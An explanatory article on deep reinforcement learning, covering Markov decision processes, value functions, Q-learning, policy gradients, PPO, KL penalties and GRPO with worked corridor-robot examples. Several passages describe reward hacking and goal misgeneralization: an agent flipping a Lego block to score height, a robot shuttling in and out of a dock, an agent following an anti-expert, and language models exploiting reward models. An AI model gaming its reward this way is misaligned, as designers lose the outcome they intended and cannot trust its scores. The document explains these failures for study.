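# How deep reinforcement learning agents improve, go off course and correct themselves

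## Agents, rewards and three meanings of "goal"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on, real or simulated, is its *environment*. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. Engineers have used the method to train programs to play Go, chess and video games, to control robot arms and to cut the energy data centres use for cooling. It is also part of the training of many language models.

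Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. A reward scores the action the agent took but does not show which action would have been best, or whether a better one existed. The agent can therefore improve only by comparing scores, which come from a rule that people wrote or that another program learned. How far this process can correct an agent's bad decisions depends on what counts as a bad decision, so some definitions are necessary.

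### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has five cells, with a stairwell in the leftmost cell and a charging dock in the rightmost. A robot starts in one of the three cells between them, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the left, and moves one cell left or right at every step. Entering the dock gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the attempt ends when the robot enters the dock or falls down the stairs. Murphy (2024) uses much the same layout as a first example in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field.

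The corridor is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of such problems. It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (left and right), a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The transitions in this corridor are certain, but the same description would also cover a slippery floor, where "right" might move the robot right only nine times in ten. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the robot's current state and action, not on how it got there. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*.

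Real agents often can't see the whole state. A robot whose camera shows a door may be at any of several doors, each requiring a different move. Designers usually give the agent some memory of what it has already seen, so that its decision can depend on that as well as the current picture.

The robot's *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One possible policy tosses a fair coin in every cell. Another always goes right. To compare them one needs a measure of success over a whole episode, and that measure is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from some moment t onward, with later rewards counting for less:

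Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot goes right from cell 1. It moves to cell 2, cell 3 and then the dock, receiving rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. We can also work backwards, because the return at any moment equals the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next moment. Under the same policy, the return is 1 from cell 3, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from cell 1.

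The discount factor, γ, affects what counts as good behaviour. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so a robot in cell 1 or 2 has no reason to prefer either direction. With γ = 1 the length of the route doesn't matter, so a robot in cell 2 could step left first, turn round and still earn the full 1. Values in between favour the short route. Murphy also interprets γ as an assumption that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each next step, so γ = 0.9 gives the agent a horizon of around ten steps. The designer chooses both γ and the reward, and a poor choice of either can produce unwanted behaviour.

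A return belongs to one particular episode. Because policies and environments can both involve chance, the theory works mostly with averages. Three of them recur constantly, and all three are relative to some policy π:

- the *value function*, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], the return to expect from state s when the agent follows π;
- the *action value*, Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], the return to expect when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards;
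- the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's own average in that state.

The symbol E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways in which chance could play out. For the coin-tossing robot, with γ = 0.9, the arithmetic gives these figures:

| Starting cell | Value of tossing a coin | Advantage of "right" over the coin | Value of always going right |
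|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 0.330 | 1.00 |

The entry for cell 2 shows how the advantage works. Stepping right leads to cell 3, from which coin-tossing earns 0.670 on average, so with one step of discounting it is worth 0.9 × 0.670 = 0.603. Stepping left leads to cell 1 and is worth 0.9 × 0.170 = 0.153. The coin picks each half the time, for an average of 0.378, so "right" has an advantage of +0.225 and "left" an advantage of −0.225. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the advantages in a state always sum to zero. An algorithm that makes actions with positive advantage more likely will improve this robot, and most methods in use today try to do roughly that.

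### One set of weights for every situation

For three cells, a designer can keep a table with a number for each cell and action. Researchers call this the *tabular setting*, and much of the theory assumes it. A table stops working when the states are camera images or positions in Go, because the agent will never visit most of them and the table gives no estimate for a state without an entry. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh show a map with estimated distances to a goal for six locations and none for two others, which the agent has not yet visited. A person would guess the missing distances from the neighbouring ones. A neural network makes similar guesses because it uses the same weights to compute its output for every state.

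A toy version with a single weight w shows how sharing a weight across cells can improve some estimates and worsen others. Let the estimated value of a cell be w times the cell's number. With w = 0.3, the estimates for the three cells are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the robot always goes right, starts in cell 3 and earns 1. The algorithm raises w to one third to match this result, and the estimates become 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the estimates for cells 1 and 2 have also improved, although the robot visited neither. Now suppose the robot starts in cell 1 and earns 0.81, and the algorithm sets w to 0.81. This makes the estimate for cell 1 correct but raises the estimate for cell 3 to 2.43, even though no episode in this corridor can return more than 1.

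A real network has many weights and can fit far more complicated patterns, but its outputs for different states are still coupled. Kang notes in lecture slides that there are typically far fewer weights than states, so a change made for one state spreads to many others, which makes learning potentially more powerful but also harder to manage and understand. The same is true when the network outputs a policy instead of a value. An update that makes "right" more likely in one corridor may also make it more likely in the next corridor, where the dock is on the left.

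The basic procedure for choosing the weights is *gradient ascent*. If θ stands for the weights and J(θ) for the expected return of the policy they produce, the gradient ∇J(θ) is the list of slopes of J, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which J rises fastest. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. Suppose the robot starts in cell 2 and θ is a single number, the probability of going right in any cell. At θ = 0.5 the expected return is 0.378 and the slope is about 1.51. A step with α = 0.1 moves θ to about 0.65, which raises the expected return to about 0.60, and further steps move θ towards its limit of 1. Someone who knows the whole corridor can calculate the slope exactly, but an agent usually has to estimate it from the episodes it has experienced. The rule uses only the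 slope at the current weights, so a much better policy elsewhere doesn't affect the step unless J happens to rise in its direction.

### What the designers want, what they reward, what the agent pursues

Textbooks tend to state the agent's goal in one line. For Murphy, it is to choose a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Some researchers go further and claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing such a sum. This is called the reward hypothesis, and Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The one-line definition is good enough for the mathematics, but it is little help in judging whether an agent has gone off course, because it treats things that can differ as a single goal.

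The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to achieve, such as a robot sitting in its dock and charging. The *reward function* is the rule that computes the number that training increases, here 1 for entering the dock and 0 otherwise. The *pursued goal* is the aim that best explains what the trained agent does, including in situations it did not encounter in training. If the robot heads for the right-hand end of every corridor, whether or not the dock is there, its pursued goal is to reach the right-hand end.

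Others make the same distinctions under different names. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates the task that a designer wants done, the proxy objective that the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at the AI company DeepMind distinguish an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the reward that the agent trained on the "intended objective", and the one that it appears to optimize the "behavioral objective". The term "intended objective" is harmless in the paper's experiments, where the reward is supposed to be correct, but it would be badly misleading if the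 designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

Of the three, the pursued goal is the hardest to establish. Designers can describe what they intended, at least roughly, and anyone can read a reward function that is written down as code, but the pursued goal has to be inferred from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour: either the agent is optimizing some reward function, or it is a "device", a policy that nothing has optimized. If the first explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable, it is reasonable to speak of a goal. The same calculation then assigns probabilities to the candidate goals, but it rarely rules out all but one. If the dock is always on the right in a robot's training corridor, "go to the dock" and "go right" predict identical behaviour. In the terms of *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), both are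 "training goals", meaning that the robot's behaviour in training is consistent with both. Only a corridor with the dock somewhere else can show which of them is also a "test goal".

This definition doesn't require any part of the network to encode a goal. The claim that an agent pursues the right-hand end is a prediction about where it will go next time, and that prediction can be wrong.

### Four failures

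With these distinctions in hand one can separate four kinds of failure that ordinary talk about an agent "getting it wrong" tends to blur.

An agent's policy is *suboptimal* if it earns less reward than it could. For example, a robot that starts in cell 1 and steps back once on its way to the dock needs five moves instead of three, and earns 0.66 when it could have earned 0.81. We can judge this from the reward function alone, without knowing what the designers intended.

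An agent may also earn plenty of reward in a way that defeats the intended goal, which is called *reward hacking*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The agent did well by the reward function, and the fault was that this function didn't match the intended goal.

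In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward function is right, but the agent competently pursues something else once circumstances change. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Finally, an agent may lose a skill. If a robot masters a corridor with the dock on the right and then trains for a long time only in a corridor with the dock on the left, it may end up turning left in both. This loss is judged against the agent's own earlier performance, and it can happen because the agent uses the same weights in both corridors.

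An observer cannot tell from the return alone which failure is present. During training, an agent that hacks its reward and an agent that has learned the wrong goal can both earn excellent returns. When an agent's return drops in a new situation, there are again at least two explanations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently in the new situation from one that competently pursues the wrong goal, and explains why the difference matters for an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works and a learned model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model helps if the agent blunders because that model is poor, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

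There is a similar conflict between fixing suboptimality and avoiding reward hacking. A stronger learning algorithm is the natural fix for a policy that earns too little reward. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that when the reward is slightly faulty, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, so the weaker algorithm ends up closer to what the designers wanted. It therefore matters which of the two failures an agent has.

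### What it means to correct course

"Correcting course" is ambiguous in much the same way. It can mean a weight update that raises reward, as when gradient ascent moves the coin-tossing robot from 0.378 to 0.60. Most claims that an agent "learns from its mistakes" describe this kind of update.

It can also mean a change of behaviour within a single attempt, while the weights stay the same. If somebody pushes the robot back from cell 3 to cell 2, a policy that always goes right will head for the dock again without having learned anything. An agent with memory can do more, such as try a different door after finding one locked. Murphy separates the agent's internal state, which changes with every observation, from its weights, which an algorithm may update more slowly. Recovery within an attempt depends on the internal state and on the responses that earlier training built into the weights.

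Those responses may well be missing. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it shared its environment with an expert that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert too and collected negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. This is one example, and agents trained differently might behave otherwise, but it shows that an agent can observe a penalty without changing its behaviour.

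In the remaining sense, an agent corrects itself by going back to pursuing the intended goal. People usually hope for this when they ask whether an agent can correct itself, but a successful weight update does not imply it. Suppose that an episode in the corridor no longer ends at the dock, and that the robot still receives a reward of 1 each time it enters. The designers still want it parked and charging. A robot that moves from cell 3 into the dock and stays there has a return of 1, while one that keeps backing out and re-entering forever has a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.26. Murphy gives a similar example from football, in which an agent with a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the game. Gradient ascent that moves the robot from parking to shuttling works as designed, because it increases expected return, but the robot then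 spends half its time outside the dock.

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In the original corridor, where the dock is always on the right, a robot whose pursued goal is the right-hand end already earns the highest possible return from all three cells. No change to its weights can raise that return, so the reward provides no signal for replacing "go right" with "go to the dock". The two goals earn different returns only when training includes a dock somewhere else.

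Correcting an agent so that it pursues the intended goal can reduce its reward. Getting the shuttling robot to park would cut its return from 5.26 to 1. If training then resumed with the reward unchanged, the algorithm would tend to undo the repair, because shuttling earns a higher return.

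## How an agent changes its policy

Resumed training would undo the repair of the shuttling robot because the updates depend only on reward. How a reward changes the policy depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms estimate the return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, as do most reinforcement learning methods for training language models.

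### Learning what each action is worth

The best-known algorithm based on estimates is *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state and revises one of them after each move. Suppose action a took the agent from state s to state s′ and earned reward r. The revision has four parts:

1. The *prediction* is the current estimate, Q(s, a).
2. The *target* is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action a′ in the new state.
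3. The *error* is the target minus the prediction.
4. The new estimate is the prediction plus α times the error, where α is a step size between 0 and 1.

Suppose the corridor robot starts with an estimate of 0.5 for "right" in cell 2. In cell 3, its estimates are 0.8 for "right" and 0.4 for "left". The robot moves right from cell 2 and receives no reward, so the target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the error is 0.22. With α = 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.61. If the robot then enters the dock, the episode ends, the target is the reward of 1, and the estimate for "right" in cell 3 rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The next time the robot moves right from cell 2, its target will be 0.81. The effect of the reward spreads backwards through the corridor, one cell at a time.

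The true value of moving right from cell 2 is 0.9, so the first target, 0.72, was wrong, because it was built from another estimate that was still inaccurate. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from every move without waiting for the episode to end, but it also passes errors from one estimate to the next, which can make learning unstable when neural networks are used.

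Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table of estimates with a neural network that takes the pixels of an Atari game as input and outputs one estimate per action. This is the *deep Q-network*, or DQN. The prediction, target and error are the same as before, but the last part now changes the weights θ:

θ ← θ + α × error × ∇Q(s, a)

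Weights that affect the prediction more also move more.

An update can increase the error it was meant to reduce, as the single-weight network from the corridor shows. Suppose the estimate for "right" is w times the cell's number, with w = 0.3, and "right" always has the highest estimate. For a move from cell 2 to cell 3, the prediction is 0.6. The target is the discount factor times the estimate for cell 3, or 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the error is 0.21. The prediction changes by 2 for each unit of w, so with α = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.21 × 2 = 0.042, to 0.342. This raises the prediction to 0.684, closer to the old target, but it also raises the estimate for cell 3 to 1.026. The target is therefore now 0.923, and the error has grown to 0.239.

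To keep the target from moving away like this, Mnih and colleagues calculated it with a separate copy of the network, which they refreshed only every so many steps. In the corridor, a frozen copy would keep the target at 0.81, and the error would fall to 0.126. They also had the agent store its moves and train on random samples from the store, a technique called *experience replay*. Successive frames of a game are very similar, and random sampling breaks up the resulting correlations in the training data.

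A Q-learning agent has no separate policy and simply takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton et al., 2000) points out two drawbacks of this. If two actions have estimates of 0.80 and 0.79, a change of 0.02 in either one can make the agent switch from always taking the first action to never taking it. The best policy may also be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any fixed choice.

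### Changing the probabilities directly

The network can instead output the probabilities directly. It commonly does this by computing a *preference* for each action, which can be any real number, and converting the preferences into probabilities. The probability of action a, π(a), is e raised to the preference for a, divided by the sum of e raised to each action's preference, so actions with equal preferences are equally likely.

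Consider first a single decision, with no later states to worry about. The expected reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a), summed over the actions. Its gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) r(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)]

The middle step works because the gradient of log π(a) is ∇π(a)/π(a), so multiplying it by π(a) gives ∇π(a). This step is useful because computing the first sum requires the reward of every action, while an agent sees only the reward of the action it took. The last expression is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the agent can estimate it by acting.

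Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of algorithms on this result and named it REINFORCE. After each draw the weights change by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇log π(a)

where b is a *baseline*, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. The direction ∇log π(a) is the one that makes the chosen action more likely. If the reward exceeds the baseline the weights move in that direction, and if it falls short they move the opposite way. Williams proved that the average of these updates points in a direction in which expected reward increases. Individual updates may point elsewhere.

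Suppose an agent chooses between actions A, B and C, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. It starts with equal probabilities, so its expected reward is 0.667. For a policy built from preferences, the exact gradient for each preference is π(a) times the action's advantage, which is its reward minus the expected reward. For A this is ⅓ × 0.333 = 0.111, so a step size of 0.4 raises A's preference by 0.044.

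| Action | Reward | Advantage | Change in preference | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.333 | +0.044 | 0.348 |
| B | 0.9 | +0.233 | +0.031 | 0.343 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.567 | −0.076 | 0.309 |

The expected reward rises from 0.667 to 0.688. B has become more likely, although it is not the best action, because the update compares each action's reward with the policy's average and B's reward is well above it. B's probability later falls as A's rises. For example, once the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average reward is 0.87. B's reward is still higher than that, so its preference keeps rising, but A's preference rises more than five times as fast, which lowers B's probability.

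### Why a baseline reduces noise

That step was exact because the calculation used all three rewards. A real agent draws one action, and its update depends heavily on which one. The table shows how the preferences for A, B and C change after each possible draw, first with no baseline and then with the average reward as the baseline.

| Action drawn | Changes with b = 0 | Changes with b = 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
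| A | +0.267, −0.133, −0.133 | +0.089, −0.044, −0.044 |
| B | −0.120, +0.240, −0.120 | −0.031, +0.062, −0.031 |
| C | −0.013, −0.013, +0.027 | +0.076, +0.076, −0.151 |
| Average | +0.044, +0.031, −0.076 | +0.044, +0.031, −0.076 |

Both columns average to the exact step, so subtracting the baseline adds no *bias*. The same holds for any baseline b that does not depend on the action drawn. Subtracting b changes the average update by −Σ π(a) b ∇log π(a) = −b Σ ∇π(a). The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and this term vanishes.

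However, the baseline reduces the variance of the update, summed over the three preferences, from 0.056 to 0.009. Without it, drawing C makes C more likely, since its reward of 0.1 is still positive, and only the larger updates after other draws offset this. With the baseline, drawing C makes it less likely straight away.

Williams reported that baselines that track recent rewards greatly speed up learning in experiments, but he had no theoretical reason to choose one baseline over another. Sutton and colleagues recommended using the best available estimate of the value function as the baseline, which makes the reward minus the baseline (r − b) an estimate of the advantage.

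### From one choice to many

In a longer task, an action affects which states the agent will face later, so a change of policy also changes how often it visits each state. One might expect the gradient to need a term for that effect, which would be very hard to estimate. The *policy gradient theorem* of Sutton and colleagues shows that it doesn't:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. The proof starts from the value of a state, V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a). Its gradient has two parts, one from the change in π and one from the change in Q. The rewards and transition probabilities don't depend on the weights, so Q can change only through the values of the next states. The gradient of V(s) is therefore a local term, Σ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a), plus γ times the expected gradient of V at the next state. Repeating this step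 for each later state gives a sum of local terms over all the states the agent passes through.

We can check this against the coin-tossing robot that starts in cell 2 and goes right with probability θ in every cell. Raising θ makes "right" more likely and "left" less likely by the same amount, so the local term is the action value of "right" minus that of "left".

| Cell | Discounted visits | Q(right) − Q(left) | Product |
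|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.340 | 0.257 |
| 2 | 1.681 | 0.450 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.660 | 0.499 |

The products add up to 1.51, the slope that direct calculation gave.

An agent has no access to Q(s, a), so REINFORCE uses the return the agent received instead. In Williams's episodic version, a single reward arrives at the end and every action in the episode receives the same credit. Suppose the robot moves left from cell 2, turns round and goes straight to the dock. Its return is 0.729, well above the 0.378 that coin-tossing earns on average, so the update strengthens all four moves, including the mistaken move left. The mistake shows up only in the average over many episodes. Williams found the episodic version especially slow and attributed this to the even spreading of credit.

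### Actor and critic

Faster methods train a second estimator, the *critic*, to predict the value of each state while the policy, or *actor*, chooses the actions. Barto, Sutton and Anderson proposed an early version in 1983. After each move the critic supplies an error signal:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the coin-tossing robot moves right from cell 2 and the critic's values are accurate, δ = 0.9 × 0.670 − 0.378 = 0.225, which equals the advantage of "right" in that cell. The algorithm multiplies δ by ∇log π(a | s) to update the actor, and uses δ to correct the critic's estimate of V(s). The robot no longer has to reach the dock before it can learn that a move was good.

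The drawback is that the update depends on the critic. If the critic overestimates cell 2 at 0.7, δ becomes −0.097 and the update makes the correct move less likely. Sutton and colleagues proved that a learned estimate of Q can still give the exact gradient if it meets a strict condition that ties its form to the policy's. They also reported a remark by Tsitsiklis that only a linear estimator may be able to meet this condition, so an ordinary deep network has no such guarantee.

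*Generalized advantage estimation* lets designers choose how much to rely on the critic. It adds up the errors from successive moves, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ and so on, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the estimate uses one reward and relies on the critic's prediction for the rest, while with λ = 1 it uses all the rewards in the recorded stretch and relies on the critic only for rewards after that stretch.

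### Limiting the size of a change

Taking many gradient steps on the same batch makes more use of experience that is slow to collect, but the gradient estimate becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the one that collected the batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reported that these repeated steps often lead to destructively large policy changes. To address this, PPO alternates between collecting a batch and making several passes through it with an objective that removes the incentive for large changes.

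Let ρ be the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch, and let A be the action's estimated advantage. For each action in the batch, PPO increases

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range by the nearest limit. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

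Suppose an action had probability 0.30 under the old policy and has an advantage of +2. After a few steps its probability is 0.39, so ρ = 1.3. The unclipped product is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, the clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the objective takes the minimum, 2.4. Raising the probability further to 0.42 would still give 2.4. The gradient is therefore zero, and the action's positive advantage no longer increases its probability.

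Taking the minimum keeps clipping from blocking corrections. If the same action had an advantage of −2, the products would be −2.6 and −2.4, and the minimum would be the unclipped −2.6. This term still has a gradient, which pushes the action's probability back down. Clipping doesn't guarantee that ρ stays within the range, however, because updates for other actions change the same weights and can move ρ outside it.

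Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while using no restriction averaged −0.39. The negative average is due to one task, in which a running robot ended up far worse than random, but clipping also scored higher than every other restriction they tried. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than a more complicated algorithm called ACER but did not usually finish with a higher score. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games and ACER in 18, but over the last 100 episodes ACER led in 28 and PPO in 19.

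### Penalties for moving away

Another way to restrain a policy is to penalize changes to it. The *KL divergence* between an old distribution p and a new one q is Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. For the exact step in the three-action example, the divergence is only 0.0014. A jump from equal probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give 0.51.

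Schulman and colleagues tried subtracting β times this divergence from the objective. They doubled β after a change that was too large and halved it after one that was too small. The best version scored 0.74, lower than clipping. This penalty limits how much the policy changes in each round of training, but each round starts from the latest policy, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

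Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty for another purpose, to keep the model close to a fixed *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers, and a language model optimized too hard for those scores can exploit the reward model's mistakes. One form of the penalty subtracts β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) from the reward for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. With β = 0.04, raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers its reward by about 0.055, whether or not the change is an improvement.

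### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A language model fits the framework of states and actions directly. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as adding that token to the text. Applying PPO to a large model takes a lot of memory and computation because PPO's critic is typically another network of about the same size. The critic is also hard to train well when the only score arrives after the last token.

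Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the critic. Their method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* or GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. PPO's clipped objective then makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the others less likely. When all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't change the policy.

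In this basic form, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a mistake in a successful solution becomes more likely along with the rest, like the robot's step to the left. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which worked better in their tests on a small model. They also moved the KL penalty from the reward into the objective, so that it no longer complicates the calculation of the advantages.

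Shao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 144,000 mathematics questions, drawing 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. When they sampled many answers per question, the majority answer was right more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. They concluded that training had mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. They suspected that their choice of questions and simple sampling method were responsible, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning in general has this limit.

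### The variants of 2025 and 2026

GRPO soon spread beyond DeepSeek, the company that developed it. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a system that trains a model to repair software, with a reward based on comparing the model's repair with the one programmers actually made. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents scoring responses in groups as a remedy for the inefficiency of older methods that scored one at a time. The drawback is that an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO therefore often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO.

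Later versions keep the group and change how the algorithm weights its answers. According to *DRA-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 called Dr. GRPO, which removes two divisions from the formula, one by the length of the answer and one by the standard deviation. In the original formula, dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, for example, each token receives −0.0058 when the answer has 100 tokens and −0.00058 when it has 1,000.

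Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets. If only one of 64 answers is right, the standard deviation is small and the successful answer gets an advantage of 7.9. Measured by the summed sizes of its advantages, this group carries about a quarter of the weight of a group in which half the answers are right. Without the division, it carries about a sixteenth. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, therefore gives relatively less weight to questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates both methods and a third, DAPO, through this standard deviation. Its bibliography includes a paper titled *Why GRPO needs normalization*, so the case for removing the division is not settled.

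DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit, a change called "Clip-Higher". *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, adopts both changes, dropping the penalty so that the model can explore more freely. The ordinary clipping limit lets a token's probability rise by a factor of 1.2 before clipping removes its gradient, which is tight for rare tokens. A token with probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, even if it starts a better line of reasoning. A higher limit gives rare tokens more room to rise in each round. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training without the clip.

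These examples come from developers who published their methods. They don't establish which variants the makers of the largest commercial models use.

### Where the reward enters

Shao and colleagues write the updates of PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods in a single form. Each update averages ∇log π over the tokens in the data, weighting each token by a coefficient that determines how strongly to reinforce or penalize it. The policy-gradient methods all reinforce actions that were followed by more reward than expected, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward: REINFORCE uses a baseline, actor-critic methods and PPO use a critic, and GRPO uses the group's average reward. Q-learning changes the policy indirectly, but it also raises its estimate of an action's value when the outcome is better than predicted.

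None of these calculations contains a separate term for what the designers wanted. A KL penalty only compares the current policy with an earlier one, which may or may not have been closer to the designers' aims. Shao and colleagues observe that existing methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and they doubt that this trust is justified. They cite PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions in which about 20% of the marks are wrong, even though trained annotators made them carefully.

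Suppose a model writes three correct answers and one incorrect answer, and a faulty grader gives the incorrect answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58, but the incorrect answer now has the positive one, so GRPO makes it more likely.

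## Does following the gradient lead to the best policy?

GRPO made the incorrect answer more likely because the grader was wrong. Suppose now that the reward is right and the agent can calculate the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from a few sampled actions. Every small enough step of gradient ascent then raises the expected return. But each step uses only the local slope, so the agent could still stop at a policy that no small change improves.

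For a long time, theory could not rule out that following the gradient would end at a policy other than the best one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes as "folklore" the accepted guarantee that policy gradient methods reach a point where the slope is zero, which need not be anywhere near the best policy.

### What theory guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues gave a much better answer for tabular *softmax* policies, which are built from preferences as in the previous section. They proved that exact gradient ascent on these policies eventually brings the return as close as one likes to the best possible. One condition is that every state has some chance of being the starting state. If the corridor robot never started in or reached cell 1, the gradient for the preferences in that cell would be zero, so they would never change.

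"Eventually" could mean a very long time. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out a rate. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, they showed that after t updates

shortfall ≤ 5 / (c²t)

where the shortfall is the best action's reward minus the policy's expected reward, and c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If the agent starts with K equally likely actions, c is at least 1/K. With three actions the bound is then 45/t, which guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 after 4,500 updates.

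The bound depends on c because of the gradient. For each preference, the gradient is again the action's probability times its advantage. The best action's advantage equals the shortfall, so the gradient's length is at least c times the shortfall. A step of size 0.4 raises the expected reward by at least a fifth of the squared length of the gradient, so each update reduces the shortfall by at least (c²/5) × shortfall². With a shortfall of 0.1, that minimum is about 0.0002 if c is one third, but 0.0000002 if c is 0.01. Dividing through shows that 1/shortfall grows by at least c²/5 per update, which gives the bound.

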